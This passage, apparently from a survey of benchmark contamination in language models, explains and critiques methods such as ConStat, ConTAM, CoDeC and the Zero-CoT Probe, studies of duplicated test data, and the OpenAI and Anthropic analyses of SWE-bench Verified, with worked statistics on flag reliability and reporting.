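Suppose two models have each memorised 40% of a benchmark and answer all of those questions correctly. They might have the same contamination score, but memorisation adds 6 points to the benchmark score of a strong model that could have solved 85% of those questions anyway, and 32 points to that of a weak model that could have solved only 20%.

A model can also gain from training on similar questions, even if it cannot recite any benchmark questions. Nobody can observe g once a model has trained on the data, so researchers estimate it from other models, other questions or new training runs.

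### ConStat: the accuracy a model should have had

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) applies reference-based comparison to accuracy. It uses "contamination" to mean inflated benchmark results, whatever their cause. The test requires a second benchmark similar to the original and a group of reference models with results on both.

A model's two accuracies aren't directly comparable, because one benchmark may be harder. ConStat therefore takes the model's percentile among the reference models on the second benchmark, and looks up the accuracy at the same percentile on the original. That is the expected accuracy. If S is a model's accuracy and F(x) is the share of reference models with an accuracy of x or less, a model M is δ-contaminated on the original benchmark D when

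$$S_D(M)-F_D^{-1}\big(F_{\text{ref}}(S_{\text{ref}}(M))\big)>\delta$$

Here is an example with invented accuracies:

| Model | Second benchmark | Original benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Reference A | 30% | 38% |
| Reference B | 42% | 47% |
| Reference C | 51% | 60% |
| Reference D | 58% | 56% |
| Reference E | 70% | 74% |
| Model under test | 51% | 73% |

On the second benchmark, the tested model matches the third-lowest of the five reference models. The third-lowest accuracy on the original is 56%, so that is what the model should have scored. It scored 73%, an excess of 17 points. The model is δ-contaminated if the evaluator sets δ at 10 points, but not at 20. Subtracting one accuracy from the other would have given 22 points, five of which come from the original being easier. (Most accuracies fall between those of two reference models, so ConStat fits a smooth curve through the matched ranks.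 It also adds a model that guesses at random, to extend the curve downwards.)

The excess could be due to chance in which reference models or questions the evaluator used. To allow for this, ConStat uses bootstrapping, which redraws both at random many times, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the excess each time. The 95% lower bound is twice the average of these excesses minus their 95th percentile. If the average in the example were 17 points and the 95th percentile 25, the lower bound would be 9 points. The p-value is the strictest significance level at which the lower bound still reaches δ. Dekoninck and colleagues set δ to zero for their published tests.

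They started with 20 reference models from developers such as Meta, Microsoft, Google and Mistral. An inflated reference model raises the expected accuracy and so makes the test more cautious. The team looked for such models by testing each one against the other 19, correcting for the number of tests. In five cases, a model did significantly worse than expected on new questions, with estimated inflation of 3 to 8 points. The largest estimate was for Mistral 7B, at about 8 points of its 39% on GSM8K. The team removed that model but kept two large Llama models with smaller excesses. This check can't find inflation that all the reference models share.

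### Which second benchmark to use

The choice of second benchmark determines what an excess means:

| Second benchmark | What an excess suggests |
|---|---|
| The original questions, reworded | The model depends on the exact wording |
| New questions in the same style | The model depends on the particular questions |
| A different benchmark for the same skill | The result doesn't extend beyond this benchmark, or the two tests differ in format |

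Dekoninck and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo reword the questions and write about 1,000 new ones per benchmark. To test ConStat, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Phi-2 on half of a benchmark, which gave 61 usable models, and took the gap in accuracy between the two halves as the true inflation. With the new questions, ConStat detected 98% of these models. The best earlier method detected 71%, even though the team had tuned it on clean data that an evaluator wouldn't normally have. ConStat's estimates of the inflation also explained 94% of the variation in these gaps.

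Testing with reworded questions can miss severe inflation. One Llama 2 model was trained on reworded GSM8K questions, and its benchmark score was inflated by 50 points. ConStat estimated the inflation at 56 points using new questions. Using reworded questions, it estimated −7 points, because the model did well on both the original and reworded versions.

Comparing scores with those on a different benchmark can flag a model for reasons other than memorisation. Phi-2 had an excess of 39 points on GSM8K compared with MathQA, but no significant excess compared with new GSM8K-style questions. GSM8K let the model write out its reasoning, while MathQA required it to choose an option immediately. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that this difference, more than memorisation, explains the 39-point excess.

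Small estimates need some caution even when the questions are well matched. ConStat's estimate exceeded the measured gap in 17 of the 18 GSM8K runs, and the average difference over all 18 was 3.6 points. Training on one half may also have helped with the other half, so that the gap understated the inflation, or the models' scores may already have been somewhat inflated before the experiment. Estimates for public models are often not much larger than that difference. The estimate was 6.5 points for Yi-34B on HellaSwag, and about 7 points on GSM8K for each of three top-ranked 7B models on a public leaderboard.

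### ConTAM: judging overlap by its effect

The Contamination Threshold Analysis Method (ConTAM), from *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, needs no second benchmark, but it does need the training corpus. Each test item gets a score between 0 and 1 for its overlap with the corpus, such as the share of its tokens in the longest matching passage. A threshold then divides the benchmark into flagged and clean items. The estimated performance gain (EPG) is the model's accuracy on the whole benchmark minus its accuracy on the clean items. If f is the share of flagged items, this is the same as

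$$\text{EPG}=A_{\text{all}}-A_{\text{clean}}=f\,(A_{\text{flagged}}-A_{\text{clean}})$$

If a model gets 80% of the flagged items right and 60% of the clean ones, and 30% of the benchmark is flagged, its overall accuracy is 66% and the EPG is 6 points.

For each model and benchmark, the researchers chose the threshold that made the EPG largest relative to its standard error. They did this for four overlap metrics, 13 benchmarks and seven models from the Llama 1 and Pythia families. The best thresholds ranged from 0.04 to 0.40, partly because the metrics differed. But even with the longest-match metric alone, the best threshold for Llama models was about 0.05 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and up to 0.23 on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. The standard deviation of the best threshold was 0.02 between models on the same benchmark and 0.1 between benchmarks, so a single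 cut-off for all benchmarks would have worked badly.

With these thresholds, the largest Llama model had an EPG of 18 points on HumanEval and 25 on BIG-Bench Hard. On two tests of everyday reasoning, COPA and SIQA, up to about half the items overlapped with the corpus, but no model had a measurable gain. On TriviaQA and HellaSwag, larger Llama models gained less than smaller ones, probably because the larger models already did well on the clean items and had less room to improve.

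### When a large gain is misleading

The EPG formula uses accuracy on the clean items in place of g, the accuracy the model would have had on the flagged items without the leak. This is fair only if the clean and flagged items are equally hard. Suppose the flagged items in the example are easier, and the model would have got 75% of them right without the leak. The leak then adds only 1.5 points, and the other 4.5 points of the EPG come from the flagged items being easier.

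Choosing a threshold because it gives a large gain makes this worse. Common phrases are more likely to match something in the corpus, and questions made of common phrases may also be easier. A search over metrics and thresholds can then pick the combination that best separates easy questions from hard ones. The researchers warn of this and note that their results are correlations. A search also picks up chance differences, just as checking many models does.

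One of the researchers' examples shows how hard it is to judge a match. A GSM8K question asks how many of 650 wheels remain after Henry assembles 57 cars and 73 motorcycles. The corpus contained a passage ending in "cars and 73 motorcycles", with a different number of cars. Only the two larger of the four Llama models answered correctly. The researchers think the match is unlikely to be a false positive, but the matching phrase doesn't reveal the answer, and larger models are better at arithmetic anyway.

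The method also can't show that a leak had no effect, because it treats overlap without a gain as a false positive. Under the loosest settings, up to around 90% of some mathematics and programming benchmarks overlapped with Pythia's corpus, but the models showed no significant gain. Either the matches were irrelevant or the models were too weak to use them.

An evaluator can reduce these risks by choosing the threshold on half of the items and measuring the gain on the other half. This keeps chance differences from inflating the gain, but the flagged items may still be easier than the rest. To check, the evaluator could test a model whose training corpus doesn't contain the matching text. If that model also does better on the flagged items, they are probably easier.

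### Whole copies of a test in the training data

With controlled training, researchers don't have to guess what a model would have scored without the leak. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models (34 million to 344 million parameters) from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 problems with full solutions. The models had to write out solutions, and a program checked the final answers.

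Accuracy stayed near that of the clean models with up to 10 copies of the test in the training data, then rose sharply at about 100. But even a single copy gave almost every model a lower loss on the test than the team estimated any amount of training on the clean corpus could achieve. A contamination score based on token probabilities could therefore detect a leak that had not yet inflated the result.

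When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy also fell to almost zero at every level of contamination they tested. These models had almost no ability to solve MATH problems, so nearly all of their accuracy on the original problems was inflation. A larger model could solve many of the problems without having seen them, so it would gain less from contamination.

The way an evaluator runs the test also affects how much memory helps. A model can pick a multiple-choice option from a weak memory, but to recite a solution it must get a long run of tokens right. If each token had a 99% chance of being correct, a 100-token solution would be entirely correct 37% of the time and a 400-token one only 2% of the time. Heavily contaminated models did better because they became more certain as the solution went on. But raising the temperature from 0 to 1, which makes a model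 choose less probable tokens more often, cut the accuracy of models trained on 1,000 copies by a factor of 40, to the level of clean models.

Later training can change the effect too. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems lowered test loss for models trained on fewer than 10 copies but raised it for models trained on more, apparently because they forgot memorised solutions. More training on fresh web text also reduced the effect of the contamination.

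For the largest model, 100 copies would be about 2% of the training text, far more than an accidental leak is likely to contribute to a corpus of trillions of words. The threshold of 100 copies may not hold for bigger models. The team also trained only one model for each combination of size and dose.

### Gains from near-duplicates

Test items that leak into real training corpora are often not exact copies. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied semantic duplicates, which are training items that pose essentially the same problem as a test item in different words or code. They searched 1% of the pretraining data and all of the later training data of Olmo 3, an open model, and had a language model judge the closest matches. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short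 Python tasks, and for 76% of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. Standard filters miss nearly all of these duplicates. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the filters combined removed 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

The share of problems with at least one duplicate is sensitive to errors by the judge. In a check against human labels, the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of pairs that weren't duplicates. With as many as 500 candidates per problem, a problem with no duplicates could be given 27 false ones. A stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs, so the result depends heavily on that second check. On the other hand, the first judge missed some real duplicates, and the search covered little of the pretraining data.

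To measure the effect, the team fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies or synthetic near-duplicates of half of a benchmark, along with worked reasoning written by a stronger model. They then tested the fine-tuned model on both halves and on a related benchmark. MuSR tests reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries.

| Benchmark and fine-tuning data | Half used for training | Other half | Related benchmark |
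|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, no fine-tuning | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR, near-duplicates | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| MBPP, no fine-tuning | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP, near-duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

On MuSR, fine-tuning on either exact copies or near-duplicates raised accuracy by about 20 points, even on questions with no duplicate in the fine-tuning data. On MBPP, exact copies helped mostly with the copied questions, while near-duplicates helped about equally on questions with and without a duplicate. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, near-duplicates barely helped, and one version of them lowered accuracy by almost 9 points.

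Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "shallow generalisation" for a gain that spreads within a benchmark but not to related ones. The gain on MuSR fits this definition, but the related benchmark is a poor check because Olmo 3 scores close to the 24% expected from guessing on it. A model might have improved at reasoning about mysteries and still failed such a hard test. The gain on MBPP doesn't fit, since near-duplicates also raised accuracy on HumanEval by almost 12 points, which looks more like real learning.

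A second experiment used a more realistic dose. In the team's MBPP search, 40% of the closest 0.1% of matches were duplicates, or about 4 in every 10,000 training examples for each test item. They added MuSR near-duplicates at that rate to 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples, replacing 500 of them. After ten passes through the data, the three models did better than their clean counterparts on MuSR questions with no duplicates:

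| Model | Gain on duplicated questions | Gain on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

Part of Olmo 3's gain on the other questions came about because the clean version's score fell from 57.4% after five passes to 51.0% after ten. The amount of contamination is also realistic only for individual questions, not for the fine-tuning data as a whole. One fine-tuning example in 20 was a MuSR puzzle, although the team had found no MuSR-like problems in Olmo 3's actual training data.

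Whether these gains count as inflation depends on what the evaluator wants MuSR to measure. They are real if the aim is to measure how well a model solves puzzles of that type, but misleading as evidence of general reasoning. The fine-tuned models would probably also do well on new MuSR puzzles, so ConStat would find little excess if it used those as its reference. Only a different benchmark could show that the improvement was narrow, and then differences in format could distort the comparison.

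### Whether a lower CoDeC score means better generalisation

Zawalski and colleagues suggest that, of two models with equal benchmark results, the one with the lower CoDeC score should generalise better. This is plausible, because if a result is the sum of general ability and inflation, the model with more inflation must have less ability. To use their Olympiad analogy, if two people do equally well, the one who hasn't practised on past problems probably has broader talent.

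The argument works only if higher CoDeC scores go with more inflated benchmark results, and the paper gives no direct evidence of that. Its experiments show that the score rises when a model trains on a dataset and is lower for contests held after a model's training. The largest models, which generally perform best, also tend to have low scores, but their size could explain both. None of the experiments takes models that did equally well on an old benchmark and compares their accuracy on new questions.

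The prediction might fail for several reasons. A model with a high score may have memorised questions that it could solve anyway, or it may have trained on the questions without their answers. Related training can also build useful skills, as the HumanEval gain suggests. Zawalski and colleagues accept that contamination isn't always bad, since a model built for advanced mathematics should train on a lot of mathematics.

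A low score may not rule out inflation either. CoDeC scores on HellaSwag were low for every model outside the Phi-4 family, but ConStat estimated inflation of 3 to 4 points on the same benchmark for Llama 3 70B, Mistral 7B and the Llama 2 70B chat model. This is only weak evidence, because the two studies mostly covered different versions of these models.

A direct test would take many models, compute their CoDeC scores on an old benchmark, and measure their accuracy on both that benchmark and a new one of matched difficulty, written after all the models were trained. The analysis could then estimate

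$$A_{\text{new}}=\alpha+\beta A_{\text{old}}+\gamma S_{\text{CoDeC}}+\kappa\log(\text{size})+\varepsilon$$

where A is accuracy, S is the CoDeC score and ε is the unexplained remainder. The claim predicts that γ is negative, meaning that among models of the same size and with the same old result, those with higher CoDeC scores do worse on the new questions. The models should come from many developers, since those from one family don't count as independent cases.

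The new benchmark would have to be large. If two models have accuracies near 50% and their errors are independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference in accuracy is about 4 points with 1,000 questions and 25 points with 30. A single AIME contest would therefore be too small for comparing one pair of models. GSM8K and its newer counterpart GSM1K would make an easier first test, since many open models already have results on both.

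Even a clearly negative γ could reflect some other difference between developers. A controlled experiment could train some copies of one model on general mathematics and others on the benchmark itself, stopping each when it reached the same accuracy on the old test. If the copies with lower CoDeC scores then did better on new problems, that would directly support the claim.

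## The risks of turning scores into yes-or-no labels, and the alternatives

An evaluator who has a contamination score, an interval and several reference scores may still publish only one word, "contaminated" or "clean". Zawalski and colleagues advise against this for CoDeC. They want readers to treat its scores "not as binary labels but as indicators of memorization intensity". Labels are easy to misread, and they omit the scores and interval that would correct a misreading.

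### A flag is not proof of training on the test

Readers will probably take a "contaminated" label on a benchmark to mean that the developer trained on the test questions. The label can't show this, because related text can produce the same score, as the held-out portions of the Pile did.

Researchers also disagree about what contamination means. Zawalski and colleagues count paraphrases, extra examples and other closely related data as sources of contamination. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Reasoning*, consider a developer who trains a model on benchmark questions with the numbers changed. If the model learns to solve versions it has never seen, they regard its benchmark result as genuine ability. One method could therefore label this model contaminated and the other could label it clean, each correctly by its own definition. It is more accurate to say that a model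 with a high CoDeC score is unusually familiar with text like the benchmark.

### A score of 46% is not a share of memorised questions

CoDeC scores are percentages of items, but a score of 46% doesn't mean that the model has memorised 46% of the questions. An untrained model, which has memorised nothing, scores about 50%, and a mixture of unrelated unseen texts can also produce a score of about 50%. Zawalski and colleagues encourage this mistake a little by suggesting that even the idea of a "probability of contamination" can be useful, though they admit that it isn't fully grounded. They also warn that a score near 50% isn't even a hint of contamination when a dataset is very varied, especially if other models score about the same.

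Estimating the memorised share takes two more numbers: the score u that the model would get if it had memorised none of the items, and the score s if it had memorised all of them. If S is the actual score, the memorised share is roughly

$$f=\frac{S-u}{s-u}$$

Suppose s is 95%. A score of 46% then implies that the model has memorised 46% of the items if u is 5%, 35% if u is 20%, 11% if u is 40%, and none if u is 46%. Unseen datasets in the CoDeC study scored from 0% to 60%, so without a clean reference model the memorised share could be anything from zero to nearly half.

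### Most flags can be wrong

Labels on single questions are especially unreliable when few of the questions have leaked. Suppose that 25 of a benchmark's 500 items are contaminated. A rule catches 80% of them (an assumed figure) and wrongly flags 6.7% of the others, the highest rate that Anand measured for completion tests that used 60% of each problem. It produces 20 correct flags and about 32 wrong ones, so only 39% of the flags are right. In general, if π is the contaminated share, t the true-positive rate and q the false-positive rate, the share of correct flags is

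$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)q}$$

With the same two error rates, the answer depends heavily on π:

| Contaminated items out of 500 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 33 | 11% |
| 25 | 20 | 32 | 39% |
| 125 | 100 | 25 | 80% |
| 250 | 200 | 17 | 92% |

The 6.7% comes from a small sample. If the true rate were 3%, 58% of the flags in the original example would be right, and if it were 16%, only 21% would be.

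The total number of flags can still be informative when most individual flags are wrong. The rule flags 10.4% of the items. Putting that into the formula for f, with u = 6.7% and s = 80%, gives 5%, the true contaminated share. The evaluator can then report roughly how many items have leaked without claiming to know which ones.

### "Not flagged" does not mean clean

If the detector catches 80% of contaminated items, as the same example assumes, only 5 of the 448 unflagged items are contaminated, so calling them clean is rarely wrong. For most real models, the catch rate is unknown and may be much lower. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, found that later training can hide contamination from detectors while benchmark results stay inflated. Distilled models may also show little recall even though their base models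 drew many flags. Anand therefore recommends treating a negative result as weak evidence.

A strict cut-off can also turn a suspicious score into a negative label. Lan and colleagues ran an older detector on Qwen2.5-Math, whose developers had trained it on the training questions of GSM8K and MATH. The detector compares a model's loss on each question with its loss on altered versions, and flags a benchmark that scores above 0.85. GSM8K scored 0.42 and MATH 0.73, so it flagged neither. The 0.73 might have led a reader to investigate further, but the label alone gave no reason to.

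### Scores just above and just below the cut-off

If two models score 79% and 81% on the same 1,000 items, the first score is ambiguous under CoDeC's bands and the second is strong evidence of contamination. But the scores' 95% intervals are 76–81% and 78–83%, so sampling error alone could account for the difference.

A yes-or-no label can flag the less certain of two scores and leave the other unflagged. In the CoDeC survey, Devstral-Small's score of 82% on AIME 2025 is above the threshold, while Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct's 77% on MATH-500 is below it. Devstral-Small's score comes from about 30 problems and has an interval of 65–92%. If the Qwen3 score covers all 500 problems, its interval is 73–80%. The data therefore don't establish which score would be higher with more problems of each kind.

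Labels also make very different scores look alike. Scores of 81% and 100% both become "contaminated", and scores of 5% and 59% both become "no evidence".

### When a decision is needed

Some users need a yes-or-no answer. Leaderboard maintainers have to rank a result or leave it out, developers have to decide whether to report a benchmark, and engineers who filter training data have to keep or drop each document. A rule fixed in advance also limits selective reporting. With only a graded score, an evaluator could call a score of 65% "elevated" for a competitor's model and "within the normal range" for their own.

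The right cut-off depends on what each mistake costs. If P is the probability that an item is contaminated, flagging it is the cheaper choice on average when

$$P>\frac{c_{\text{false}}}{c_{\text{false}}+c_{\text{miss}}}$$

where the two costs are those of a false flag and of a miss. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false flag, it makes sense to flag anything with a probability above 9%. If a false flag costs ten times as much, the probability has to be above 91%. A flagged item in the earlier example has a 39% chance of being contaminated, which may be enough to drop it from a test but not to accuse a developer in public. An evaluator who publishes only the label has chosen one set of costs for everyone.

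The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, shows how a measured effect can lead to a better decision than a label. Anthropic found that its training data contained most of the question-and-answer texts of CharXiv Reasoning, a test about charts from scientific papers, and many of the images of MMMU-Pro, a test built from material such as exams and textbooks. A yes-or-no label based on whether test material was in the training data would have meant rejecting both benchmarks.

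Anthropic then rewrote 100 CharXiv items so that the answers changed but the difficulty stayed about the same, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Claude Mythos Preview and two competing models all scored higher on the new versions, so the company kept the benchmark. With only 100 items, the comparison could have missed score inflation of a few points. Anthropic could not write equivalent versions of most MMMU-Pro questions, so it could not estimate the effect of memorisation and left those results out.

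### The score with its interval and reference scores

The simplest alternative to a label is to publish the score with its interval and other models' scores on the same data. A fixed cut-off treats Phi-4's 70% on HellaSwag the same as Qwen2.5-7B's 70% on the problems in MATH-500. The median score is 3% on HellaSwag and 31.5% on the MATH-500 problems, so readers who see the medians can tell that Phi-4's score is far more unusual for its benchmark.

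This format adds one line to a report, but it leaves the interpretation to readers, who need to know which of the reference models are clean.

### An evidence score from 0.5 to 1

Lan and colleagues tried to express the strength of the evidence as one number. Their test, the Zero-CoT Probe, makes a model answer a reasoning problem immediately, without writing out its reasoning (its "chain of thought", or CoT). The model then answers rewritten problems with new numbers. In one GSM8K problem, a 12-inch stack of six books has 80 pages to the inch, so each book has 160 pages. In the rewritten version, a 15-inch stack of five notebooks has 90 pages to the inch, so each notebook has 270. A model that does much better on the originals has probably memorised links between questions and answers.

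Stopping the model from reasoning makes a large difference to the comparison between original and rewritten problems. When Qwen2.5-Math could write out its steps, it solved 95.8% of the original GSM8K training problems and 96.2% of the rewritten ones, so the comparison showed no sign of memorisation. When it had to answer immediately, it did significantly better on the originals.

A statistical test turns the gap into a p-value, the chance of a gap at least that large if the model had no advantage on the originals. The next step converts the p-value into a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if the benchmark is contaminated than if it isn't. The exact factor would require a model of how contamination affects the results, so Lan and colleagues use an established upper bound:

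$$\text{BF}\le\frac{1}{-e\,p\ln p}\quad\text{for } p\le 1/e,\qquad\text{and } 1 \text{ for larger } p$$

Finally, they assume that contamination had a 50% probability before the test. The evidence score, which they call contamination confidence, is then

$$C=\frac{\text{BF}}{\text{BF}+1}$$

It runs from 0.5, when the test found nothing, towards 1. The table below adds a new calculation of the same bound for a lower starting probability:

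| p-value | Bound on the Bayes factor | Evidence score (50% before the test) | Same bound with 5% before the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 8.0 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| 0.001 | 53 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

Many researchers would call a p-value of 0.05 significant, but it raises the probability of contamination to at most 71% if half of all benchmarks are contaminated, and to at most 11% if only one in 20 is. This conversion works for any valid p-value. A CoDeC score higher than those of 24 unseen control datasets has a p-value of 0.04, so its evidence score could not exceed 0.74.

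The score can also be misread, because it is an upper limit on the probability of contamination, not the probability itself. A score of 0.5 only repeats the starting assumption, though readers might take it as a finding that contamination is as likely as not. Since the score can't go below 0.5, it can never count as evidence that a model is clean.

Lan and colleagues say the score measures the severity of contamination as well as its likelihood, but their results show that it depends heavily on sample size. They fine-tuned a model on paraphrased questions from the benchmark Omni-MATH and tested it on samples of different sizes. A 10-point gap in accuracy gave a score of 0.578 with 50 questions and 0.794 with 100, while an 8-point gap gave 0.999 with 500 questions. A report should therefore give the gap as well as the score.

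The result also depends on whether the test uses the share of correct answers or the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of the right answer. These are the scores for four models on the GSM8K test split and MATH-500:

| Model | GSM8K, accuracy | GSM8K, token probabilities | MATH-500, accuracy | MATH-500, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | 0.617 | 0.998 | 0.520 | above 0.998 |
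| Qwen3 | 0.501 | 0.565 | 0.715 | above 0.998 |
| GPT-4o | 0.855 | – | 0.984 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.550 | – | 0.549 | – |

Accuracy alone gives almost no evidence that Qwen2.5-Math is contaminated on MATH-500, while token probabilities give very strong evidence. Lan and colleagues argue for graded results but then describe GPT-4o as contaminated on both benchmarks. The GSM8K result rests on a gap of 2.7 points. If the probability of contamination was 5% before the test, it would be at most 24% after a score of 0.855.

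### Graded verdicts and the end of SWE-bench Verified

A graded verdict uses a few ordered categories instead of a number. OpenAI used one when it investigated SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a bug and the project's code, and must write a patch that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting results on the benchmark in February 2026.

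OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every problem: its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the problem description, the official patch and the tests, and could vary its approach over 15 turns. After each turn, a judge model graded the answer from "none" to "strong" by how much new information about the problem it contained. A second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away in the strong cases.

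For some problems, all three models reproduced the official patch or exact details of the problem statement. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word. OpenAI published only examples, not the number of problems in each grade, so readers can't tell how widespread the memorisation was. OpenAI also chose models that don't reason at length before they answer, so the probes didn't directly test the reasoning models that companies use to get their best results.

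*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) had already found memorisation with a different test. Ten OpenAI and Anthropic models had to name the file that needed fixing, given only a description of the bug and the project's name. The best accuracy was 76% on SWE-bench Verified, 71% on other SWE-bench problems, 68% on newer problems from the same projects, and no more than 53% on popular projects outside the benchmark. The models seem to know SWE-bench's 12 projects especially well and to have some familiarity with the individual problems as well. A yes-or-no label would have hidden this pattern, though differences in difficulty could explain part of it.

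OpenAI's case rested on faulty problems as well as contamination. The company audited 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six software engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited problems. In 35.5%, the tests required one particular way of writing the solution, in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults. OpenAI describes these faulty problems, about 82 in total or 16% of the benchmark, as extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

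These faults make memorisation more useful. OpenAI says one early sign of contamination was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one problem require a parameter called "edit_only", which the description doesn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software. A model that has memorised the official fix can pass such a test, but an equally capable model that has never seen the fix will probably fail.

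The faulty tests were therefore a large part of the reason for the decision. OpenAI reported how common they were in its audit, but did not report how common memorisation was. It now recommends SWE-bench Pro, a harder set where the same probes found fewer and milder cases of memorisation and did not elicit a complete official patch.

### Results over a range of cut-offs

Anthropic continued to report SWE-bench Verified, but checked whether its conclusion depended on the threshold it chose. A version of Claude compared each of the tested models' patches with the official one, and gave each a memorisation probability from 0 to 1. It looked for signs such as identical code where other solutions were possible, and had instructions to discount similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A second, rule-based check looked for copied comments.

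Anthropic flagged a problem if any attempt by any of the models crossed the cut-off. It removed the flagged problems, recalculated every model's result, and repeated this over the whole range of cut-offs. At a cut-off of 1.0, all problems stayed in, and lower cut-offs removed more.

| Benchmark | Problems | Claude Mythos Preview, all problems | Claude Opus 4.6, all problems | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
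| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 points |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 297 | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 points |

At Anthropic's reference cut-off of 0.7, the filter removed 8–15% of each benchmark and reduced Claude Mythos Preview's lead by at most 3.5 points. Even the smallest lead would still be at least 6 points. The model stayed well ahead at every cut-off, though the results became erratic once fewer than about 30 problems remained. Anthropic concluded that memorisation doesn't explain the improvement over earlier models, and pointed to similar gains on private tests.

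As Anthropic put the flagged problems back in, the older models' pass rates fell while Claude Mythos Preview's stayed about level, a difference that reporting only one cut-off would have hidden. Anthropic acknowledges that the new model may have memorised some of the harder problems that the older models couldn't solve.

Varying the cut-off doesn't test the detector. If a model remembers a solution but writes it differently, the detector may give the patch a low probability of memorisation, and the problem will then stay in the scored set at most cut-offs. Anthropic also reports no false-positive rate for the detector on problems that the models can't have seen. A stable lead over an older model doesn't rule out inflation in the 93.9% score. If OpenAI's audit is right, a model that solved every sound problem and none of the 82 faulty ones would score 83.6%. Claude Mythos Preview must then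 have solved at least 51 of the faulty ones, whether from memory, by good guesses about the hidden requirements, or because they were easier than the auditors thought.

### A specimen report entry

A useful entry gives the decision and the evidence for it. The example below covers Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, which the 80% threshold alone would not flag. Its verdict is one of four grades: none; weak, if the result could easily be chance; moderate, if the score is far above those of clean models; and strong, if a different kind of test gives the same result. The grades are only a suggestion, and nobody has measured their error rates.

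| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and data | Qwen2.5-7B; the 500 problems in MATH-500, without their solutions |
| CoDeC score | 70% (95% interval 66–74%) |
| Absolute threshold | Below 80%; the whole interval is in the ambiguous band |
| Clean reference models | Pythia 1.4B and 12B: 4% and 5% |
| Other models | Median 31.5% across 32 models; 12 score 57% or more, so they may share a leak |
| Unseen control | 6% on AIME 2025, so the model does not score high on everything |
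| Different kind of test | A further-trained version, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, completed 8.8% of the problems exactly from their first 60%, and none of 60 newer AIME problems |
| Decision | Red flag, because of the gap from the clean models |
| Verdict | Strong evidence of memorisation; no proof of how the problems entered the training data |
| Inflation | Not measured; compare accuracy on new problems of equal difficulty |
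| Selection | Chosen as an example after the scores were known, so the gap may look more striking than it would in a planned test |
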